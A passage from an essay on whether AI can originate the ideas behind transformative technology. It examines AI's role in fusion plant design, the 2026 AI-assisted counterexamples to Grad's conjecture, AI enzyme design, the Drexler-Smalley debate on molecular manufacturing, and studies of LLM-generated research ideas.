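| Heat removal | Temperature and stress in a wall under a known heat load | The width of the exhaust layer in a plant, and erosion over months |
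| Component life | How many atoms the neutrons displace | The strength of materials after years of fusion neutrons |

Calculation works well where the laws are known and the parts are simple. Turbulence also follows known laws, but its swirls vary so much in size and speed that a full simulation takes an enormous amount of computing. The behavior of materials is even harder to predict. Researchers can test steel in a fission reactor, but the neutrons there have less energy than fusion neutrons and create much less helium for each displaced atom. These tests therefore leave gaps in the evidence that a better search program would not fill.

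Small errors can also matter a great deal. If a designer calculates a breeding ratio of 1.05 and the true value is 10% lower, the plant will run out of fuel. An optimiser that trims the blanket to save money will tend to select layouts where the calculation overestimates the ratio.

### What AI does in fusion now

In fusion, AI has its longest record in plasma control. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that a reinforcement learning system had controlled the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak. The researchers specified the plasma's position, current and shape. The system learned in a simulator to produce them by adjusting the voltages on 19 coils, then made these adjustments on the real machine 10,000 times a second. It held several different shapes and, for a short time, two separate plasmas in the same chamber. The DeepMind group later improved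 the accuracy of the shapes by up to 65% and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less.

In 2024 a team led from Princeton demonstrated a system on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego that estimated the risk of a tearing instability, in which magnetic surfaces break and rejoin, about 300 milliseconds ahead. The system then adjusted the heating and shape of the plasma to keep that risk low.

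These results are strong because the researchers tested the systems on real plasmas. But the plasmas lasted seconds and made little or no fusion power, and the systems learned from simulators or from records of earlier runs. Nobody has such records for a plasma that mostly heats itself. A controller for a plant will first have to learn from simulations of conditions that no tokamak has reached, and people will have to decide how much to trust it when the plant first runs.

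Fusion researchers also train neural networks to stand in for slow simulations, as the designers of gravitational-wave detectors have begun to do. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory is building a computing platform called STELLAR-AI to connect such models with simulation codes and experimental data. The platform could shorten calculations that now take months. It is a sensible investment in infrastructure, but it doesn't yet show that AI can produce a better plant.

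Stellarators suit optimisation because a few dozen numbers can describe the plasma's surface, and a simulator can calculate the magnetic field inside it. Much of this work uses conventional mathematical methods without machine learning. In 2022 the physicists Matt Landreman and Elizabeth Paul used such methods to find fields that come extremely close to *quasisymmetry*, a hidden regularity in the field's strength that stops particles from drifting out.

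A search like this depends on a quick way to tell whether a field will hold the fast helium nuclei (alpha particles). Tracking each particle with Newton's laws is accurate but very slow, while the usual approximation is fast but can be badly wrong. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Crack 70-Year Fusion Puzzle, Paving Way for Clean Energy*, a team from the University of Texas, Los Alamos and the company Type One Energy found a method in 2025 that is ten times faster than the standard approach and just as accurate. Josh Burby, who led the work, said there was no practical way to answer the question without it. That overstates the case a little, since designers had already found fields with very low calculated losses. Still, the evaluator needed a new idea, and people came up with it.

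### Three plant designs

ARC, a tokamak, shows how a plant design can depend on a new material. A group at MIT developed the first version in a design class and published it in 2015. It was designed to produce about 525 MW of fusion power and 190 MW of net electricity. The design used new superconducting tapes that keep working in very strong magnetic fields. For a fixed ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field gives sixteen times the power. The stronger field allowed the group to plan a much smaller machine.

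Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company founded by MIT researchers, is building a tokamak called SPARC and plans to follow it with a larger ARC plant in Virginia that would deliver about 400 MW. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to simulate SPARC and look for good ways to operate it. People had long since chosen the type of machine, the magnets and the general layout by then, so AI did not originate the plant, though it may well improve how ARC runs.

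Helios, a stellarator design that the American company Thea Energy published in December 2025, would turn about 1,100 MW of heat into 390 MW of net electricity. It replaces the usual twisted coils with large flat coils and a few hundred small ones, also flat, and software sets the current in each small coil. If a builder places a coil slightly wrong, the software can compensate by changing the currents nearby. Thea has tested a three-by-three array of the small coils. People supplied the working principle here too, and that principle gives software a task that a fixed set of twisted coils would not.

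Proxima Fusion, a German company, and scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics designed Stellaris. They put physics and engineering constraints into one optimisation, so a change that helped the plasma but overloaded the supports would lower the design's score. NS Energy quotes a description of Stellaris as the first plant design of its type to meet all the major constraints at once in electromagnetic, structural, thermal and neutron simulations. If this is right, it is a good example of a search for a design that meets a long list of human requirements. But the simulations can't provide the measurements in the right-hand column of the table. Proxima plans to test a magnet in 2027 and to run a demonstration stellarator, Alpha, in 2031.

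### Grad's conjecture

In autumn 2026, AI models helped settle whether the smooth, layered plasma that stellarator designers aim for can exist in a ring without some special symmetry. Physicists and mathematicians had argued over this since 1967.

In a steady plasma, magnetic force balances pressure:

(∇ × **B**) × **B** = ∇p, with ∇ · **B** = 0.

Here **B** is the magnetic field and p is the pressure. The equations imply that each field line stays on a surface of constant pressure. For good confinement these surfaces should be nested, like the layers of an onion stretched into a ring, with the highest pressure in the middle.

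The difficulty comes from field lines that close on themselves. As a line goes round the ring the long way, it also winds round the short way. The number of short turns per long turn is the *rotational transform*. If it is a ratio of whole numbers, such as 2 or 5/2, the line eventually returns to its starting point. On a surface made of such lines, the sum of length divided by field strength must be the same along every line, or the equations give infinite currents. A perfectly round ring meets this condition automatically. In an irregular ring whose transform varies from surface to surface, the condition applies to infinitely many surfaces at once.

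In 1967 the American mathematician Harold Grad thought that smooth solutions of a general kind were "very unlikely". Dietrich Lortz proved in 1970 that some irregular rings work, but they had mirror symmetry and a transform of zero, which made them useless for confinement. In 1985 Grad claimed more firmly that smooth solutions do not exist in smoothly varying families outside certain symmetric cases, and mathematicians later turned his claim into a precise conjecture.

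Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026) gave the first counterexample in September, in *Counterexamples to Grad's Conjecture*. They started from a known solution in a straight tube whose elliptical cross-section tilts back and forth, then proved that a long enough tube can bend into a closed ring without losing its smooth layers. This isn't a design for a stellarator, because the field is zero along the centre of the plasma and the field lines wind only the short way round. The mathematicians set up the problem in July and wrote a detailed plan of the proof. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 to fill in technical details and, with continuous guidance, to write a version in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs.

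Later that month, *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (Landreman, 2026) gave explicit formulas. The simplest family starts from a round ring that the Soviet physicist Leonid Solov'ev described in 1968. Magnetic field lines are under tension, and in this field the tension force at a point (x, y, z) is −(x, y, 4z), as if springs were pulling the line towards the centre, with equal stiffness along x and y. Landreman's solution scales the ring by a factor of √(1 + ε) along x and √(1 − ε) along y, and the forces still balance. With ε at 0.5, the ring becomes 22% longer along x and 29% shorter along y.

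The condition on closed lines also follows from the springs. A point moving along any field line at a speed equal to the field strength swings once along x and y in the time it swings twice along z. So every line closes after one long turn and two short ones, and gives the same sum, 2π.

Landreman's other family is more complicated but closer to the case that worried Grad, because its transform varies between layers. In his worked example, the transform rises from 2.2869 at the centre to 2.2878 at the edge. This small change is enough that field lines close on some layers and never close on others.

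Landreman writes that he discovered the solutions using GPT-6 Astra Pro, which also drafted parts of the paper, and that he confirmed every equation himself. He does not say how much direction he gave it. The discovery is a better candidate for machine originality than the September proof, where people had supplied the plan. The stretching trick looks almost obvious in hindsight, and its ingredients had been available for 58 years. The problem also had an excellent evaluator, because a person can check a proposed formula by substituting it into the equations.

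### What Gemini 4 Argon contributed

Google's work began after both refutations. Landreman had ended his paper with open questions, including whether explicit solutions could exist without *stellarator symmetry*. A plasma has this symmetry if half a turn about a horizontal axis leaves its shape unchanged. Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026) answered the symmetry question on 7 October in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*. Landreman was a co-author, and most of the others worked at Google DeepMind.

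Issan and colleagues gave Landreman's paper and a list of its open questions to Gemini 4, running as a small team of agents. Within hours, the agents proposed promising solutions that break the symmetry. For the stretched ring, the new solution adds a term that treats up and down differently before the stretching. For the other family, it allows complex values for a constant that Landreman had taken as real. In both cases, setting the extra number to zero gives back Landreman's solution. Issan and colleagues chose the problem, steered the agents, put the results through several rounds of hostile review and rederived everything themselves. They say the specific model, Gemini 4 Argon, helped with the drafting and the checking code.

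The headline of TechRadar's *'It's over, AI won'* credits Argon with shattering the conjecture in a few hours. The article itself more accurately describes the work as an extension of existing solutions.

Two more papers in November went further. Issan, José and colleagues (2026), in *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods*, found solutions with any number of repeating segments. Earlier explicit solutions had at most two, while Wendelstein 7-X, the large German stellarator, has five. Then de Lacy and Sato (2026), in *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group*, found a ring-shaped solution with no symmetry at all.

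| Work in 2026 | What it added | AI's part | Who set the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, September | First smooth counterexamples | Filled in details of the proof and wrote the Lean code | The mathematicians |
| Landreman, September | First explicit formulas with a usable kind of winding | Found the solutions and drafted parts of the paper | Not described, but the conjecture dated from 1967 |
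| Issan and colleagues, October | Explicit formulas without stellarator symmetry | Proposed the solutions | The researchers, from Landreman's list |
| Issan and colleagues, November | Any number of repeating segments | Worked through the analysis under guidance | The researchers |
| de Lacy and Sato, November | No symmetry at all | Helped to find the solution | Not described |

*Counterexamples to Grad's Conjecture of Any Knot Type* (Enciso, Peñafiel-Tomás and Peralta-Salas, 2026) extended the result to rings tied in any knot, though knotted rings are unlikely to be used in commercial power plants.

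None of these papers describes a machine choosing the problem. The October case is the least clear, because Astra Pro had drafted parts of the paper that contained the open questions, but people decided to publish those questions and pursue one of them. The models did real intellectual work on questions that people had asked, much as other models have done in pure mathematics.

### What the counterexamples change for a plant

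They barely change the design of a plant. Engineers designed and built the Wendelstein 7-X stellarator while Grad's question was still open, and its plasma doesn't need perfect surfaces to work. As Gómez-Serrano and colleagues point out, the widely used codes VMEC and DESC assume nested surfaces and look for the best solution of that kind. Other codes allow the surfaces to break up.

Designers don't always want perfectly nested magnetic surfaces either. In Stellaris, the field near the edge forms *magnetic islands*, closed pockets that interrupt the nesting and guide the exhaust to the divertor. A theorem about surfaces that stay perfectly nested all the way out therefore has little relevance to this edge.

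In practice, these solutions help engineers check the evaluator. In one of Landreman's examples, the average plasma pressure is exactly 2/57 of the magnetic pressure, or about 3.51%. A code that returns 3.4% for the same case has an error. Engineers could already run exact tests on round rings, but not on strongly irregular ones with this kind of winding. The October solutions extend the tests to the parts of a code that handle fields without stellarator symmetry, which need twice as many numbers to describe. Landreman also finds it reassuring that such plasmas can exist in principle.

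Balanced forces don't make a plasma stable, any more than they keep a pencil standing on its point. The November paper by Issan and colleagues proves that all three of its families are unstable. They consider a small movement that swaps neighbouring bundles of field lines and adds a slight compression of size c. The change in energy is

½ ∫ g² [−2c + c²(B² + γp)] dV,

where g depends on position and γ describes how the plasma resists compression. When c is small enough, the negative term is larger, so the movement releases energy and will grow. The solutions are good for testing software, but no one could run a plant on them.

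### Design, data or ideas

The coils, the blanket layout, the supports, the control system and the order in which robots replace worn parts are design problems. Engineers know the working principles and can simulate much of what they need to evaluate. AI is likely to help most with these problems, and it doesn't need to set its own goals to do so. Stellaris suggests that conventional optimisation can already do much of this design work.

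The larger gap is in data. If a wall has to last five years at 20 displacements per atom a year, testing an alloy to the full dose at that rate takes five years, whether a person or an AI system proposed it. AI could help by narrowing a thousand alloys to ten, because a test facility has room for a limited number of samples. Engineers in Spain are building a source of suitable neutrons, but it will take years to produce a full set of results. Measuring the behaviour of a self-heating plasma and the real breeding ratio also requires machines that people have yet to run.

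It is harder to say whether fusion lacks any essential idea, but new ideas still help. enikos.gr's *Επιστήμονες ανακάλυψαν μια αναπάντεχη «συντόμευση» για την πυρηνική σύντηξη* reports that physicists at Princeton added four factors to a criterion from the 1950s. They calculated that a plant would need much less heating to reach a self-sustaining plasma if its operators raised the temperature first and the density afterwards. Many companies plan to do the reverse. This improvement came from rethinking a familiar calculation, and a general model might well produce something similar if asked.

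New ideas can be helpful without being necessary. People already have working principles for confining the plasma, breeding tritium and making electricity, and several companies have combined them in complete designs. On present evidence, engineers need measurements more than a new principle to build a first plant, so fusion gives little support to the view that transformative technology must wait for autonomous invention. That could change if tests show that no known material for the divertor or the wall survives long enough to make the plant worth running. Engineers would then need a different way to take the heat, such as a wall of flowing liquid metal, and perhaps one that nobody has thought of yet.

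## Molecular machines as a test case

Molecular engineering is more uneven than fusion. AI can already design useful proteins, but people who hope to build factories out of molecules lack some of the ideas they need, as well as the measurements.

"Molecular machine" can refer to things of very different importance. The simplest is a protein that either binds to a chosen molecule or, as an *enzyme*, speeds up a chosen chemical reaction. A protein machine, such as the rotary motor that bacteria use to swim, has moving parts. *Atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler's later name for molecular manufacturing, would use machines much stiffer than proteins to bring reactive molecules together at chosen points, building objects large enough to hold.

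Drexler worked out the physics of such machines in *Nanosystems* (1992). GiveWell's 2015 overview, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, reproduces his targets. Each device would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the length of a short chemical bond, and perform more than a million operations a second. Together the devices would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours), and the production system could double itself in the same time. New enzymes are valuable to medicine and industry, but only this technology would be transformative in Drexler's sense.

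### How AI designs a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Cells use 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. If a laboratory had tested a billion sequences every second since the Big Bang, it would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶ by now.

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington developed much of the software that makes this search practical. Lauko, Pellock and colleagues (2025), in *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, used it to design enzymes that split esters, a common type of chemical link that also holds polyester together. They worked in five steps:

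1. *State the function.* Chemists specify which chemical groups must surround the target molecule at the most strained moment of the reaction, and where each must sit. Here they wanted a serine to attack the ester, a histidine to pass hydrogen back and forth, an acidic amino acid to steady the histidine, and two groups to stabilise a negative charge.
2. *Generate a backbone.* The program RFdiffusion learned to restore known protein structures after its developers had scrambled them with random noise. Given pure noise and the fixed catalytic groups, it removes the noise in stages until a plausible protein backbone surrounds them.
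3. *Choose a sequence.* Another network, LigandMPNN, selects amino acids that suit the backbone. A physics-based program then adjusts the structure, and the two programs take turns three times.
4. *Predict the fold.* AlphaFold2 predicts the structure from the sequence alone. The researchers keep a design only if each catalytic amino acid lands within 0.1 nm of its intended place.
5. *Make and test it.* The researchers order DNA that encodes the design, put it into bacteria, and measure whether the resulting protein splits an ester that glows when it breaks.

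The third step shows why learned models make the search tractable. If B is the backbone and a₁ to a₁₀₀ are the amino acids, the network breaks one enormous choice into a hundred small ones:

p(a₁, …, a₁₀₀ | B) = p(a₁ | B) × p(a₂ | a₁, B) × … × p(a₁₀₀ | a₁, …, a₉₉, B).

The network computes 20 probabilities for each of the 100 choices, or 2,000 for a whole sequence. It can find a suitable sequence without evaluating most of the 10¹³⁰ possibilities because it has learned from natural proteins which amino acids fit together, and because many different sequences fold into nearly the same shape and it needs only one of them.

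People supplied the working principle in the first step. Serine hydrolases are a textbook example of how enzymes work, and the chemists took the geometry of the reaction from quantum calculations and natural enzymes. The program contributed the structure around that geometry, and some of its folds were unlike those of any known hydrolase.

Newer software needs less input from chemists. Users of the first RFdiffusion had to specify where in the chain each catalytic amino acid would go. In *Atom-level enzyme active site scaffolding using RFdiffusion2*, Ahern, Yim and colleagues (2025) widened the design space by improving its description, so chemists now need to specify only the reactive atoms. On a benchmark of 41 active sites, the researchers generated suitable structures for all of them, while earlier methods succeeded on 16.

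### How many designs worked

Splitting an ester takes two main stages. The serine first captures half of the ester, and then water has to release it so that the enzyme can start again. Many earlier designs captured one molecule and stopped. Lauko and colleagues reported their failures as well as their successes:

| Round | What the researchers changed | Designs tested | Split an ester at least once | Released it and repeated |
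|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple active site, with fold prediction as the only check | 129 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Added a check on one key hydrogen bond | 192 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | Full active site, checked at two stages of the reaction | 132 | 20 | 2 |

The additional checks came from PLACER, a network that predicts how the atoms in an active site will settle at each stage of a reaction. The researchers ran it 50 times for each stage and counted how often the necessary bonds formed. In the second round, more than 98% of the designs that had passed the fold prediction failed this check. Later, the researchers generated new sequences for a working enzyme from the third round. Of the 45 designs they had checked at two stages, 9 were active, compared with 8 of the 11 they had checked at all four. The group of 11 is small, but this is good evidence that a better evaluator can greatly reduce the number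 of failed trials.

Chemists describe an enzyme's speed with the equation

v = k_cat [E][S] / (K_M + [S]),

where [E] and [S] are the concentrations of enzyme and target molecule. The number k_cat is how many reactions each enzyme performs per second when it has plenty to work on, and K_M is the concentration at which it reaches half that speed. When targets are scarce, what matters is the ratio k_cat/K_M, called the catalytic efficiency.

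After several more rounds of redesign, the best of these enzymes had an efficiency (k_cat/K_M) of 220,000 per molar per second. Some natural enzymes are less efficient on similar test molecules. The digestive enzyme chymotrypsin, for example, reaches 3,530 on one of them. But acetylcholinesterase, which clears a signalling molecule from nerve junctions, exceeds 100 million on its natural target. The new enzyme's efficiency is high mainly because it binds its target tightly, which gives it a very low K_M. Its k_cat is only 0.057 per second, or about one reaction every 18 seconds.

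Zinc enzymes from the same laboratory are faster. *Computational design of metallohydrolases* (2026) describes two rounds of 96 designs each. According to Plenty of Room's newsletter article *AI-Designed Metalloenzymes*, the first 96 designs came from 5,120 generated structures. Of those 96, 86 produced soluble protein and 5 were clearly active. The best had an efficiency of 16,000, compared with 3 to 60 for earlier designs of this type. The second round raised this to 53,000, with up to 1.5 reactions a second.

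Braun, Tripp and colleagues (2025) report a much higher success rate in *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding*. They made 35 proteins to break a particular carbon–carbon bond, and 32 (91%) showed some activity. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 5% for the zinc enzymes, because the team started with four amino acids that other researchers had optimised through laboratory evolution, and counted any activity above the background. Only seven of the enzymes were too fast for a single lysine in a water-repelling pocket to explain their activity. The method is very good at rebuilding a known active site in a new protein, which is valuable but easier than finding the active site.

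*Zero-shot design of a de novo metalloenzyme*, a preprint by El Nesr, Dürr and colleagues (2026), makes the strongest claim of the year. They used an evolutionary algorithm, broadly the method behind NASA's bent-wire antenna, to arrange the atoms around two zinc ions. One design sped up the splitting of phosphate compounds by a factor of up to 3 × 10¹³ on their measure, comparable to natural enzymes that catalyze this reaction. Rosetta Commons' *A Zero-Shot Approach to de novo Metalloenzyme Design* (2026) adds that the active site's structure has no precedent in nature. If so, the design is better evidence of machine originality than a new fold around an old active site, although people chose the metal, the reaction and the measures of success.

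Designers still often refine their proteins with *directed evolution*, in which they mutate a protein, keep the best variants and repeat. In *Design-Evolution Synergy Enables New-to-Nature Enzyme Chemistry* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues combined it with computational design to make enzymes for a reaction unknown in nature, which builds a ring common in medicines. Seth Woodbury, who worked on the zinc enzymes, said in the Institute for Protein Design's *Introducing RFdiffusion2* (2025) that the software lets researchers create, in weeks, enzymes that "begin to rival" those that evolved over billions of years. This is fair for some reactions, but the 2026 review *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis* finds that designed enzymes still tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and that design works best for reactions scientists have already studied closely.

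### What the evaluators miss

Fold prediction works well partly because biologists have measured hundreds of thousands of protein structures and put them in a public archive. No comparable archive exists for enzyme activity. *Katalyst*, a 2026 paper on predicting enzyme speed, contrasts more than 248 million known protein sequences with tens of thousands of speed measurements (k_cat values), which laboratories made under differing conditions. Programs are therefore much better at predicting whether a protein will fold than whether it will be a fast enzyme.

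The structural archive also contains misleading examples. Scientists often add zinc to a solution to help proteins crystallise, and some of it sticks to the protein in places where it has no biological role. Rosetta Commons reports that models trained on these structures, including AlphaFold 3, could assign high confidence to zinc sites that made no biological sense. A second model trained on the same archive could easily make the same mistake. El Nesr's team removed the misleading examples and retrained their own models.

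Sometimes an evaluator correctly checks a design against an incomplete requirement. Bhattacharya, Adornato and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay of stability and dynamics in the optimization of a highly proficient de novo enzyme*, examined what two rounds of directed evolution had improved in a computationally designed enzyme. The designers had specified how the enzyme should hold the molecule at the peak of the reaction but not beforehand, so the starting molecule moved around too much in the active site. Mutation and selection corrected this problem because the laboratory test measured the whole reaction.

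### From shapes to moving parts

In 2022 Alexis Courbet and colleagues in Baker's laboratory reported protein axles and rings that assembled into axle-and-rotor pairs. Electron microscope images showed the rings at several angles around their axles, as the designers had hoped. The assemblies were an advance in designing parts that fit together but can still move. Only random collisions with surrounding molecules turned them, as often one way as the other, so they were not motors.

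A motor has to use energy to favour one direction. If each forward step releases energy ΔG, the ratio of backward to forward steps is e^(−ΔG/kT), where kT, Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, is the typical energy of random thermal motion. When ΔG is 5 kT, the motor takes about one step back for every 150 forward. At 20 kT, roughly what cells get from one molecule of their fuel, ATP, it takes about one back for every 500 million forward. Using 20 kT on each atom in a kilogram of carbon would require only about 1.2 kilowatt-hours, so reliable movement doesn't have to use much energy.

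The harder part is designing a protein that releases the energy at the right moment and changes shape in the right way. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Enzymes* explains that most design methods treat proteins as fixed objects, because the structures they learned from came overwhelmingly from crystals and other frozen samples. PLACER improves on this somewhat by checking several stages of a reaction, but it predicts each stage separately and covers only the atoms around the active site. Designers can specify what a motor should do and use a microscope to see whether it turns, but they lack a quick and accurate way to reject bad motors on a computer.

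### Why Drexler thinks the path has reopened

Drexler proposed in 1981 that protein design would lead to machines that could build other devices by positioning reactive molecules precisely. Proteins were an attractive place to start because cells already make them to order from a genetic sequence. But designing them proved very difficult, and progress disappointed him for forty years. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, an article in his newsletter AI Prospects, he argues that AlphaFold and diffusion models have now removed this obstacle.

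His case for going further rests partly on how machines scale. A robot arm one metre long that moves at a metre per second completes about one motion a second, while an arm 100 nm long moving at the same speed completes about ten million. Each motion of the small arm handles a proportionately tiny load, but the arm can process its own weight in material ten million times faster. Enough such arms working side by side can also make large products.

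GiveWell describes one intermediate machine Drexler has in mind, a printer made of biological molecules that would operate in liquid. Motors would respond to light by moving the printer's head about a nanometre at a time. The head would uncover chosen sites on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach there. Later generations would use stiffer materials and work more precisely. Drexler accepts that the chain of developments is still long, and expects that "design will again be the bottleneck, and AI will again set the pace".

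The first part of Drexler's argument is sound, since protein design was a real obstacle and AI has removed much of it. The forecast about pace is less secure. In the work on serine hydrolases, researchers alternated between design and measurement, and they needed laboratory tests to discover that the early enzymes were getting stuck. Drexler's wider argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology, because he thinks more ordinary advances in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar effects.

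### Smalley's fingers

The best-known attack on atomically precise manufacturing came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that a molecular assembler would need tiny fingers to control each atom near the reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, there would not be room for enough of them. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom might bond to the finger carrying it and not come off.

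Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. A tool would hold a reactive molecule and press it against the right spot, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. He pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already guide reactions without fingers. In their published letters of 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes depend on water, which limits what they can make. Drexler said that his later machines would work without liquid. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together would often produce the wrong reaction, because chemistry depends on the movements of many surrounding atoms.

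Drexler had the stronger case on Smalley's objection about fingers, because the objection applied to a machine Drexler wasn't proposing. Smalley's last objection is stronger. An enzyme guides a reaction with carefully placed chemical groups on several sides, and nobody had shown that a dry mechanical tool could do so for a wide range of reactions. GiveWell found no one in its interviews who thought the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

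The serine hydrolases provide some evidence on Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. In the early designs, each enzyme bonded to part of its target and did not release it, as Smalley had feared. The researchers overcame this in two third-round designs by adding more catalytic groups and checking another stage of the reaction. So designers can sometimes solve the sticking problem, one reaction at a time. But a water molecule freed the enzyme in these designs, and a dry machine would need another way to release its target.

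### What the 2006 review concluded

At Congress's request, a US National Research Council committee examined the proposal in its 2006 review of American nanotechnology research. GiveWell reports that the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. The committee still did not accept them as a reliable basis for predicting what future factories could do. It said nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency such systems might reach, and it recommended funding experiments to connect the theory to something people could build.

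Drexler calls these recommendations favourable, and critics can point to the committee's refusal to endorse his figures. Both readings are accurate. The committee treated the question as open and said experiments would have to answer it.

The error rate is one example of how much depends on the missing measurements. If a machine misplaces a share e of the atoms it adds, the share of N-atom parts with no errors is (1 − e)ᴺ. For a part with a million atoms, an error rate of one in a million leaves 37% of parts perfect, while a rate of one in 100,000 leaves fewer than one in 20,000 perfect. Engineers could avoid much of this waste by first making 1,000-atom blocks and discarding the faulty ones. At an error rate of one in 10,000, only about a tenth of the blocks would be faulty. But the factory would need a quick way to detect a single misplaced atom, and each step of joining blocks would have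 its own error rate.

Heat also causes errors by making tools jiggle. A tool with stiffness s moves by about √(kT/s). At room temperature, a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves by about 0.02 nm, and one a hundred times softer moves by about 0.2 nm. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nm apart, so the softer tool would often reach the wrong one. This is why Drexler wants to move from proteins to stiffer materials, and why his printer in liquid would work to a nanometre, about ten times coarser than his final target.

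### The trouble with diamond

Diamond and similar materials are the stiffest candidates, and much of the theoretical work on molecular manufacturing has focused on them. Engineers could try to skip proteins and build diamond parts directly with a scanning probe microscope, which moves single atoms with a very sharp tip. IBM researchers used one to spell out the company's name in atoms. GiveWell found that experts disagreed about building parts this way. The physicist Philip Moriarty was more hopeful about it than about proteins, but thought only a limited range of materials would work.

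A single tip is extremely slow. If it placed one atom a second without a mistake, it would take 12 days to build a part with a million atoms and 32 years to build a machine with a billion. Later critics, some of whom have used such microscopes, add that stray gas molecules stick to highly reactive surfaces even in a very good vacuum, that tips pick up clumps instead of single atoms, and that surfaces rearrange themselves. Cooling the equipment reduces some of these problems. Supporters reply that a sealed workspace and better-designed tools could control the rest, as engineers control friction in larger machines, but neither side can show it is right without building something.

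Simulation is also weaker here than for proteins. The computing time of one standard high-accuracy method rises with roughly the seventh power of the system's size, so ten times as many atoms take about ten million times as long. Common approximations scale with about the third power, but they can misjudge the small energy differences that decide whether a reaction goes as planned. A learned model could imitate the accurate method in much less time, as some already do for ordinary chemistry, but nobody has a large set of measured diamond machine parts to check it against.

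From this, the critics conclude that even a very capable AI system would need years of laboratory work to make a first working machine. This is a strong argument against designing the whole technology in one attempt, but a weaker estimate of how long the work must take, because AI could suggest the most informative experiments and look for parts stiff enough for simple mechanical calculations to be reliable. Those parts would still have to pass a first test in the laboratory.

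### From protein machines to a factory

In 2016 and 2017 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes molecular nanotechnology, held workshops on using AI for this work. One participant, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, described what amounts to narrow engineering AI, with simulators as the evaluators. *Artificial Intelligence for Nanoscale Design*, by Duettmann and Lewis, lists what participants said they needed, including a way to predict structures from sequences of building blocks, better models at the molecular scale, and a reliable database of molecular machines. AlphaFold has since supplied much of the first for proteins. The other two are still seriously lacking for any machine that has to move.

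| Step towards general manufacturing | Is there a clear requirement? | Is there an evaluator? | What it awaits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme for a chosen reaction | Yes | Good for the fold, weak for speed, with a quick laboratory test | More measurements of activity |
| Protein motor that turns one way | Yes | Laboratory test, but no reliable fast simulation | Data on proteins in motion |
| Printer in liquid, accurate to a nanometre | In outline | None for the whole device | A first prototype |
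| Stiffer machines that the printer can build | Only in part | Accurate calculation for small pieces | A choice of material and a way to make it |
| Dry, stiff tools accurate to 0.1 nm | Yes, in *Nanosystems* | Calculation for single reactions | Measured error rates |
| Factory that copies itself | Yes | None | All of the above |

Narrow engineering AI already does the work in the first row, and the second looks like an extension of that work with better data. An essential concept is most clearly missing in the fourth row. Someone has to find a material that soft machines can assemble piece by piece in liquid and that is stiff enough to make the next generation of tools. GiveWell reports that Richard Jones, a physicist who thinks the protein route is the more promising of the two, doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones. Drexler expects several generations of materials in between.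 Engineers can't fully specify any of these in advance, because the requirements for each depend on what the previous one turns out to be able to make.

A general model might well suggest candidate materials and reactions if people asked for them. The request is easy to write, and chemists could test individual reactions before anyone built a machine. So the missing concept is a reason to expect that this technology needs more invention than a first fusion plant does, but it doesn't show that the AI must choose the problem itself, since Drexler chose it in 1981. Yudkowsky and Ngo debated the separate question of whether a model able to solve the problem would also be a dangerous agent.

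As with the rotating joint, testing may take up most of the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the route takes five generations of machines, each generation takes 20 rounds of tests, and each round lasts six weeks. The tests alone would take more than 11 years. An evaluator that halved the number of rounds would save nearly six of those years, so the gains from PLACER matter beyond enzymes. A generation that needs an unfamiliar material could take far longer than these figures assume.

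People also have to decide to pay for the tests. In 2015, nine years after the committee recommended experiments, GiveWell found no focused research programme aimed at atomically precise manufacturing. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, told GiveWell that a version of the technology powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Jones and Moriarty thought it was further off.

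## Tests of whether AI can originate ideas and choose problems

Molecular engineers lack some of the concepts they need, and a general AI model might supply a few of them if people asked. The better current models are at originating ideas, the more likely this is. A model that worked without being asked would also have to choose good problems. Researchers have been testing both abilities since 2024, mostly with controlled tests in AI research, where an experiment needs little more than a computer.

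### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one research idea each. The writers chose from seven topics, such as reducing bias in language models or improving their mathematics. For each chosen topic, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for related papers and produced an idea of its own. A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style, so that the prose would be less likely to reveal its source. 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without being told whether a person or the system had written them.

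The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, averaging 5.6 out of 10 against 4.8, a statistically significant difference. They rated the AI ideas as slightly less feasible, but that difference could be due to chance.

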